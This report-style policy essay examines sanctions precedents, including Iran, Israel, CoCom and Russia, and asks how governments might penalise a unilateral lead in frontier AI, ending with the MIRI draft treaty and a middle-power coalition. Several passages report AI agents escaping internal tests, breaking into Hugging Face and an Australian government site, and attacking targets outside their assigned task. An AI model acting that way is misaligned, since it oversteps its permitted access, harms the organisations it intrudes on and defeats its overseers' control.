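A state that imposes sanctions can threaten foreign companies as well as the target. A 1996 American law threatened foreign companies that invested in Iranian energy. The European Union and Japan protested, but Drezner credits the law with keeping most foreign capital out of Iran. The law did not change Iran's foreign policy.

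Such threats work less well against a large country that is willing to defy them. Anderson and colleagues point out that by 2022 Iran was selling more oil to China than in 2017, when American sanctions did not cover those sales. Iran had to offer discounts, so the sanctions still cost it money.

### Israel and Resolution 487

Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though outside estimates put its arsenal at about 90 warheads. The Security Council has directly asked it to accept inspections, but only because Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor under IAEA safeguards near Baghdad on 7 June 1981. In Resolution 487, adopted unanimously twelve days later, the Council strongly condemned the attack and called upon Israel "urgently" to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards.

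Israel did not do so, and the Council imposed no penalty. The United States had made clear that it would not accept sanctions. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, negotiated a text without them with Iraq's foreign minister, which allowed the United States to vote in favour. Lists of vetoes omit cases like this one, in which the threat of a veto changes a draft before the vote.

The United States could also protect Israel in organisations where it had no veto. In 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency and withheld funding for several months. An organisation that depends on one member for much of its budget has to take that member's wishes seriously, even if the other members can outvote it.

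Sanctions might not have worked in any case. Israel had probably been nuclear-armed since the late 1960s, and its leaders regarded the weapons as insurance against destruction. Only the United States had much economic leverage over Israel, and it had accepted since 1969 that Israel would keep its arsenal if it stayed quiet about it. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls building a bomb under a great power's protection "sheltered pursuit".

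### The controls on the Soviet bloc

The Soviet Union could veto any Security Council sanctions on itself, so Western governments restricted its access to technology outside the Council. From 1950 they coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris that eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO member except Iceland. CoCom is the closest Cold War precedent for today's controls on AI chips. It had no treaty and worked much like the later Nuclear Suppliers Group, but its lists also covered conventional weapons and industrial goods with military uses.

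CoCom's members argued constantly about which exports to restrict. The United States usually wanted longer lists, and European governments, which traded more with the East, wanted shorter ones. CoCom survived until 1994, probably because it required much less than a trade embargo. A country could keep selling the Soviet Union pipes and machinery while withholding advanced computers. The members also made most of the world's best electronics and machine tools, so the Soviet Union had few other suppliers.

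A single company could still seriously undermine export controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled equipment for milling submarine propellers. American officials said it helped make Soviet submarines quieter and therefore harder to find. Some analysts replied that the submarines had begun to get quieter before the equipment arrived. The Soviet Union also ran a large espionage programme to get technology it could not buy.

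By the 1980s Soviet computers were many years behind American ones. CoCom's export controls were partly responsible, but so were central planning and the Soviet habit of copying Western designs, and nobody has a good way of separating these causes. The controls did not stop the Soviet Union from matching the American nuclear arsenal. They can therefore be said to have partly constrained the Soviet Union, in fields where the West was far ahead and the Soviets needed a steady supply of new equipment.

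### Russia since 2022

The sanctions on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are a test of whether a coalition can hurt a nuclear-armed permanent member of the UN Security Council. On the second day of the invasion, Russia vetoed a draft resolution condemning it, so the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others acted under their own laws. They froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, banned exports of advanced technology to Russia and later barred their companies from helping to ship Russian oil sold above a set price.

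In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by less than 2 per cent and then grew by about 4 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, largely because of military spending. India had bought hardly any Russian oil before the war, but within two years Russia supplied more than a third of its oil imports. China replaced many Western suppliers, and Western chips reached Russian arms factories through traders in Turkey, Central Asia and Hong Kong.

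Growth figures understate the damage, because weapons production adds to national output without raising living standards. Russia had to sell its oil at a discount, and by late 2024 its central bank had raised interest rates to 21 per cent to contain inflation. Russia could still get most of the goods it needed, but at much higher prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices it paid China for export-controlled goods rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while the prices other buyers paid for similar Chinese goods rose by about 9 per cent.

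The sanctions on Russia are good evidence that a coalition can hurt a great power without the UN Security Council, and that large third states can keep the harm bearable by continuing to trade with it. They are poor evidence about penalties for a new weapon, because Russia had broken the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and the governments that joined the sanctions had watched it happen. Those governments would have less reason to accept the economic costs of sanctions over a weapon that no law forbids and nobody has used.

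### What the General Assembly can do after a veto

The General Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950 applies when a veto prevents the Security Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly can then meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. Nine Council members can call the session, and the veto does not apply because the vote is procedural. The resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A new weapon would be at most a threat to the peace, so the Assembly could use this procedure to recommend sanctions but not military action.

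In May 1951, when China was fighting UN forces in Korea, the UN General Assembly recommended that all states stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. CoCom's members went further and applied stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union. The difference soon made little sense, because the Soviet Union could buy goods and pass them on to China, and Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957.

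In March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. It did not recommend sanctions, and many of the 141 states in favor never imposed any. In April the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council. It also decided to debate every future Security Council veto within ten working days, and held the first such debate in June, after China and Russia blocked new sanctions on North Korea.

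The Assembly can also set up its own investigators, as it did for crimes in Syria in 2016 after years of vetoes. In principle it could do the same for a weapons programme, although the investigators would depend on governments for access. It can ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, but the answer may not settle the question. In 1996, in reply to such a request, the judges found no general ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and they could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

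Drezner's results give sponsors a reason to seek an Assembly vote even though it binds nobody. He counted an organisation as supporting sanctions if it called for them, so a recommendation would count. A vote with many abstentions would probably reassure coalition members much less than a Council decision, because every government would remain free to leave.

### When rivals enforced a rule together

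The United States and the Soviet Union could each veto almost anything the other wanted, but they cooperated for decades to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. They began as competitors, and in the 1950s both gave up secrecy and shared nuclear technology with their allies, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), which summarises research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller. Soon afterwards they worked together to create the IAEA and put safeguards on that assistance. The Soviet Union helped China towards a bomb before cutting off its aid, and China tested one in 1964.

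In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ten years later a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and American intelligence confirmed the finding. Western governments pressed South Africa not to test, and it abandoned the site.

Coe and Jane Vaynman theorize that the superpowers could police their own sides only because most countries complied voluntarily, in return for peaceful technology and the assurance that their neighbours would comply too. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and found support for it.

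The rule suited both enforcers, since each already had the weapon and neither had to give anything up. They also made exceptions for countries they needed, as the United States did for Israel and Pakistan. Their cooperation is therefore a much stronger precedent for rivals keeping a technology from others than for rivals restraining each other.

The two also dominated the market for reactors, so a buyer could not easily avoid their conditions by buying elsewhere. But of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun between 2000 and the early 2020s, the United States supplied four, while China and Russia together supplied nineteen. In 2014 the United States had to accept a non-binding statement from Vietnam that it would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell Vietnam reactors with fewer conditions.

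The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that the United States, Russia and China still share an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and could revive past cooperation. That shared interest competes with others, as Russia's change of position on North Korea shows.

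## What would count as a unilateral gain in frontier AI, and what has been said so far

The United States and the Soviet Union could work together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because they agreed on what counted as acquiring them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state by whether it has exploded a nuclear device, and seismic stations can record an explosion within minutes. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, has no comparable event. Companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these systems over weeks or months, test them in private and keep improving them after release. Governments that wanted to respond to one country's lead would first have to agree on what that country had done.

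### Four events a rule could name

A rule could apply to training a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, a capability testers have measured, the release of a model, or its military use.

| Event | Who would know | Who makes the gain | Rule broken today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute limit | The developer, its data-centre operator and perhaps intelligence agencies | Usually a company | No international rule |
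| A measured capability | The developer and anyone it allows to run tests | Usually a company | No international rule |
| Deployment | Everyone if it is public, very few if it is internal | Usually a company | National law, if the system does harm |
| Military use | The armed forces concerned | A state | The laws of war, if the particular use is unlawful |

### Training above a compute limit

Developers can estimate the computing needed to train a model by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, and by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training takes about 29 days with 100,000 chips and almost ten months with 10,000.

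A compute limit resembles the limits on enriched uranium in the Iran deal because both apply to an input that is expensive, countable and hard to do without. Satellites can photograph a data centre that holds 100,000 chips, and its electricity use is hard to hide. But a photograph does not show what the chips are calculating, and the same building may serve thousands of ordinary customers. Inspectors would need the operator's records or a device that monitors the chips.

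The limit would also go out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later with an eighth of the compute and stay far below the limit.

The European Union's AI Act already requires a company that crosses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to notify the European Commission within two weeks and accept extra safety duties. Crossing the threshold breaks no rule, and the duties fall on the company regardless of its home government's views. Several authors have proposed treaties that would make such a threshold a binding limit on states.

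### A measured capability: GPT-6 Astra

The event in AI closest to an announced nuclear test so far came on 1 September 2026. That day the American developer OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, this level meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

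The world learned about Astra's rating because OpenAI published it. The British government also had its own evidence, since its AI Security Institute tested the model before release. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported that Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. The institute ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, whereas the version sold to the public refuses advanced cyber requests. A rule about measured capability would therefore have to specify which version of a model to test and with what tools, and most governments could not check the result themselves.

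A state that tests a bomb usually wants its rivals to know, but a company has much less reason to publicise a dangerous capability if the announcement brings penalties. The company also controls both the tests and the rating scale. If a treaty attached sanctions to the label "Critical", developers would be tempted to test less thoroughly or to rate their models lower. The case also involved no breach, because OpenAI applied a voluntary policy to its own product and no treaty or Security Council decision limits what a model may be able to do.

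On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with its full cyber capabilities limited to a small group of testers. Such restrictions keep a tool from some defenders as well as from attackers. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the company had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express.

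Governments have mostly complained about access in general terms. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's ambassador raised "technology denial" at the Security Council in November. China's ambassador spoke against technological barriers at the same meeting. Both may have been thinking more about American chip controls than any cyber model. Still, their complaints suggest that a government may call another country's capability dangerous and also want to use it.

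### Deployment, and systems that act before release

Governments could base a rule on public release without needing special inspectors, because a release is easy to see. But a model can cause harm before its developer releases it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from an internal test. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic, another American developer, has reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. A rule that applied only on release would have missed all of these incidents, and it would also miss a government that kept its best model for its own use.

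On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an agent from OpenAI, a US company, had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. Australia would have had a complaint against the United States if American intelligence officers had done this, but here its complaint was against a company. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to injure another state, but there is no public evidence that the US government knew what the agent was doing.

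### Military use

Military use is the easiest of the four events to attribute, because a state is responsible for whatever its armed forces do, but it is among the hardest to observe. A missile strike looks the same to outsiders whether an officer or a model chose the target, and a government can use AI to plan operations or find software flaws without fielding any new weapon.

Existing rules prohibit some uses of AI, but not having the underlying capability. A commander who launches an attack that cannot be directed at a military target breaks the laws of war, with or without AI. A state that belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention violates it by using a model to develop a biological weapon.

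No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers landmines and blinding lasers and makes decisions by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reports that governments remained divided over whether to negotiate binding rules.

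### When a company's gain counts as a state's

Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state is generally responsible for a private company's conduct only if the company exercises government authority, the company acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Licensing a company, taxing it or buying its products is not enough. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to the Russian technology site CNews. He was claiming American companies' work as a national achievement, but that would hardly make the United States legally responsible for it.

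Governments could solve this problem by treaty, as they have before. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for national activities in space even when private companies carry them out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's required safeguards also apply no matter who owns the nuclear material. As with AI, a private company can operate space or nuclear technology while its government licenses it. But governments drafted both treaties in the 1960s, when states ran most space and nuclear programmes themselves. Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2023 that the private sector's leading role in AI had few parallels in other strategic technologies.

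### What the Security Council has heard

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency. The speeches summarized in the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* were mostly about disinformation, cyberattacks and human control. China's representative called AI a double-edged sword whose effects depended on how people used and regulated it. The United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Ghana's representative came closest to addressing unilateral gains, urging the world, without naming any country, to "constrain the excesses of individual national ambitions for combative dominance".

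The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Its position hardened under President Trump. At a debate South Korea organised in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

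France called the meeting of 23 September 2026 after the summer's incidents, and it was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that agents had escaped containment and taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked governments to ban using AI to develop biological weapons and to agree on common tests and incident reporting, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

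The permanent members disagreed about who should make the rules. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted a global system that kept AI development from outpacing people's ability to understand and control it. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public protection to companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause and the Council should stick to sharing good practice. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency.

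China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. According to CNews, he also said that the opposing position would serve an attempt by "some major powers" to keep their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. He presumably meant the United States. At a debate that Latvia convened on 24 November, Xinhua reported, he opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their affairs, again without naming a country. China has an interest in this position because it is trying to catch up with American companies and wants fewer restrictions on its chip purchases.

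Guterres told the November meeting that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for common baselines for frontier systems, independent oversight and accountability for companies. He was asking for rules that do not yet exist, so he could not accuse anyone of breaking them.

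The UN Charter would allow the Security Council to find that a country's AI capability was a threat to the peace. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) notes that the Council has barely worked out what AI means for such findings, and that its procedures suit identifiable actors better than companies and opaque systems. The larger obstacle is that the United States and China could each veto such a finding, as the Soviet Union could have vetoed one about its bomb in 1961.

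The NYU Center on International Cooperation also argues that repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control" across debates helps build customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding. This could happen for human control over weapons, which the American and Chinese governments have both endorsed in some form. It is much less likely for a limit on capability, because custom depends heavily on what the most affected states do and accept, and the United States, which has the most advanced companies, has objected openly every year since 2025.

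### The General Assembly, the G7 and BRICS

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual forum for all governments. Guterres launched the dialogue that September, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. The panel could help governments agree on what a dangerous capability is. But it has no power to inspect a company, and the Assembly excluded military AI from both bodies' work.

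The Assembly deals with military AI in separate resolutions. In December 2024 it adopted its first general resolution on the subject by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked for states' views. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports large majorities for resolutions on autonomous weapons in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such votes make it common knowledge that most governments want rules, but the Assembly addressed these resolutions to all states alike.

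A Russian draft against the monopolisation of AI by a few companies and states came closer to addressing one country's lead. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved it in late November 2026. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gives the result as 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, and the full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) confirms that the draft excludes military uses, so its sponsors were asking for a share of the technology and did not treat the lead as a security threat.

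Milder texts have won much more support. An American resolution on safe AI passed without a vote in March 2024, and the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that 140 countries backed a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation that July. The difference suggests that countries stop agreeing on AI when a text would put a particular country at a disadvantage, much as they did over missile defence in 1999.

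The G7's main contribution is the Hiroshima process of 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct under which organisations developing advanced AI in any country should test their systems and report on the risks. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement in July 2025 calling for the UN to lead on AI governance and for developing countries to have fair access. The two groups differ on who should set the rules, but neither text condemns a country for being ahead.

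### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under the present arrangement in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the Chinese government calls the technology AI and the White House calls it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The announcements therefore don't commit either side to anything about superintelligence in the usual sense, meaning AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

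US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. But he said they would keep competing, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This goes beyond Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.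 However, Bessent's account comes from a television interview, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and the Chinese summary mentions only human control in general. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared a day or so after the meeting.

Trump said after the meeting that minimal safeguards would be good. When reporters asked what those safeguards would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Without definitions, neither government could accuse the other of a breach. The incident channel is still useful, because a government can report that an agent has escaped without settling whether anybody broke a rule. It resembles the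 Cold War hotline in this respect, though officials could pass on a warning only after learning of the incident from a company.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met that day and issued a joint declaration. Putin said the three broadly agreed that AI's security threats needed attention, but the summary in Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) lists nuclear risks, non-proliferation, energy and UN reform, and does not mention AI.

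### Whether anyone has censured a state

As of late November 2026, none of these bodies appears to have censured a state by name for an AI capability. Fu's reference to "some major powers" and the Russian draft's reference to "few companies and states" come closest. When Albanese disclosed the intrusion into the Australian website, he named OpenAI's agent but did not accuse the United States.

UN bodies name countries when they have a rule to cite. In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee approved a Japanese draft resolution by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. It states that North Korea cannot be recognised as a nuclear-armed state and calls on it to return to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). The sponsors could rely on the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state and on twenty years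 of Security Council resolutions. A government that wanted a similar statement about an American or Chinese AI model would have no equivalent treaty to cite.

### What governments could refuse to recognise

In 1998 the permanent members denied India a status defined by treaty. No treaty defines an "AI power", so other governments have no equivalent status to withhold. They could instead refuse practical benefits, chiefly certificates and access to their markets.

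Civil aviation has the best-developed system of this kind. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state must accept another state's certificates for aircraft and pilots if the standards behind them meet an international minimum, and may refuse them otherwise. In January 2014 the United States found that India's aviation authority no longer met the standard and barred Indian airlines from adding flights to America. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015.

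The Indian case resembles AI in that a government vouches for private companies whose products operate in other countries. Governments could agree to accept one another's tests of frontier models and then reject those of a country that refused inspections or hid incidents. The Indian case shows why this can work. The United States asked for something specific, the remedy was affordable, and relief followed within fifteen months. But American officials had an international standard to measure India against, and AI will have no comparable standard until governments agree on the common baselines that Guterres requested.

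Restricting market access needs less agreement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and in serious cases it can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. In early 2025 Italy's data-protection authority blocked the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices. They cited privacy and security, not China's progress in AI. DeepSeek has since released stronger models, and because anyone can download them, banning its app does not keep the technology out of a country.

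Losing a large market would hurt a company that depends on sales, and the company might press its own government to accept tests or inspections. The loss would matter much less to a government using a model for cyber operations or weapons research, since the model, like a bomb, works without anyone's recognition.

A refusal would also harm the governments that made it. Nuclear suppliers could withhold reactors and fuel that India wanted, but in AI the leading country would own what everyone else wanted. The 79 governments that voted for the Russian draft were asking for more access to the technology, and a government that barred the strongest models would have to defend its networks with weaker ones.

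## Proposals to penalise a state that builds superintelligence alone

No treaty penalises a state for building superintelligence, but several researchers have drafted rules that would. The researchers disagree mostly about who could enforce such rules. One draft relies on the United States and China acting together, and another on middle powers, which are economically significant states that cannot compete alone at the AI frontier. A third relies on each rival's threat to sabotage the others. No government has adopted any of these proposals, so the only way to judge them is by their reasoning and their resemblance to the nuclear cases.

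### A ban led by the United States and China

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Under the draft's fifteen articles, members would stop all work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until they could do it safely. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

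Nobody can safely test for that, so the trigger is a compute limit. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union requires a developer to notify it. They would also ban more than 10²³ operations of further training on existing models. Any permitted run above 10²² operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site.

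Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The American laws of the 1970s on reprocessing plants avoided questions of intent in the same way. But a harmless model could also trigger the penalties. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model of December 2024, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the proposed limit.

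Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips. This research is much harder to detect than a data centre, since a few people with ordinary computers could do some of it.

To make the limit enforceable, members would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips exceeding the equivalent of 16 H100s into declared and monitored buildings. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

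An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Other countries could join the agreement without joining the council. A technical body would track chips and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

This arrangement gives two countries the kind of veto that five hold on the Security Council. A surprise inspection needs consensus, and so apparently does a finding that a member has broken the rules, and the accused does not have to abstain. China and the United States could therefore each block an inspection of their own data centres. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and encouraging them to check on each other with their own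 intelligence services. Scher and colleagues accept the inequality between members because no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers. Smaller members would have to trust those two not to cheat together.

### What non-members would lose

A ban that covered only its members would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore includes penalties for countries that do not join.

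The main penalty is being denied chips. Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a non-member, and any such sale would need authorisation. Members would also need authorisation to sell other advanced chips to non-members. The draft defines an advanced chip by a manufacturing standard that the industry reached more than ten years ago, so the term covers the main chips in phones and many of those in cars. A strict authority could therefore impose something close to an embargo on modern electronics.

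Chip denial looks feasible because few companies supply the industry. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Three companies, two Korean and one American, dominate production of the specialised memory. MIRI argues in a post that non-members' existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete.

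A large technical lead and a constant need for new equipment helped CoCom's controls on the Soviet bloc, and both conditions also hold for AI chips. The proposed coalition would also include China, the country most likely to build a rival supply chain. Without China, the denial of chips would be much weaker, and China would become its main target.

The fifteen articles do not ban imports from non-members, but MIRI suggests in its post that members refuse AI services developed outside the agreement. Companies outside it would save the cost of monitoring and could undercut companies inside, which would then press their own governments to leave. An import ban removes this advantage and gives outside companies a reason to want their countries to join. It would work much less well against models that anyone can download.

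A non-member could escape these penalties by joining and accepting inspections. Members could normally buy chips from one another, and MIRI wants richer members to share computing power and help poorer ones pay for monitoring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain. A new member would start to receive chips soon after joining, so this promise is easier to believe than a promise to lift sanctions some years later.

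MIRI calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can deal with a country that pursues a dangerous technology. North Korea is an odd choice, since it got nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their commentary. Its case shows that many governments can agree to punish a violator, but MIRI needs them to stop a violator before it succeeds, because MIRI believes a single superintelligence could be fatal.

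### From sanctions to military force

Under the draft, a member that suspected another would first complain to it. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the "protective actions" described in Article XII.

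Any member could take protective actions on "credible evidence" that a state, member or not, was working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits. The member taking action would normally begin with milder measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed, it could sabotage the project with a cyber operation, seize chips, or destroy them in a military attack.

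A member could skip the milder measures in an emergency. Since Scher and colleagues expect AI threats to develop quickly, governments might well treat most cases as emergencies. The frontier training run described earlier takes about a month, and few sanctions would hurt a large economy within that time.

Under the draft, an attacking state would have to name its targets publicly and say what would make it stop. It could not seize territory or try to change the other state's government, and it would have to stop once the coalition certified that the forbidden work had ended. These limits address the fear, raised by Gaddafi's fall, that a state that disarms will be attacked anyway. But they cover only protective actions, and no article says when members must lift economic sanctions. The council would review each attack afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States or China could block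 criticism of its own attack.

The legal basis is also weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack, but even that wider reading is hard to apply to training a model. A non-member would keep the Charter's protection against the use of force, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not accepted it.

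### Leaving the agreement

A member could withdraw on the same grounds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows, but with twelve months' notice instead of three. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states could still take protective actions against it after it left.

Scher and colleagues want these withdrawal terms in their draft treaty because of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They say they found little precedent for them in earlier treaties. The terms would probably work against a country with a few data centres. But the United States would have to give up most of its AI industry to leave lawfully, and a president who had decided to race for superintelligence would be very unlikely to do that. The terms could also deter governments from joining. Scher and colleagues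 mention devices that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, but they left these out of the draft.

Proponents of such penalties say that no government is ready to sign an agreement. MIRI's *Summary* describes a slower route. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would start tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 is a small part of the second step.

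### A coalition of middle powers

A separate draft agreement would start without either superpower. It argues that a middle power cannot win a race to superintelligence, or stop one on its own. A middle power could ally itself with a superpower, but it would have to hope that its ally did not lose control of the technology, and that it could keep its independence once its ally had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to override all rivals. In the draft's view, middle powers would do better to work together to put pressure on both superpowers.

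The agreement would enter into force once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments could sign without giving up much or provoking anyone, and each signature would help make it common knowledge that others were willing to act. The drafters consider the threshold high enough for the coalition to hurt a superpower and low enough to reach without one as a member.

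The population requirement is the harder of the two. At market exchange rates, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea produce more than a quarter of world output, but they have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. The European Union and India would just meet both requirements, with roughly 21 per cent of output and 23 per cent of population between them. The coalition would therefore almost certainly need India or several other large developing countries. India has already complained about "technology denial", so persuading it to begin by restricting trade in AI would be hard.

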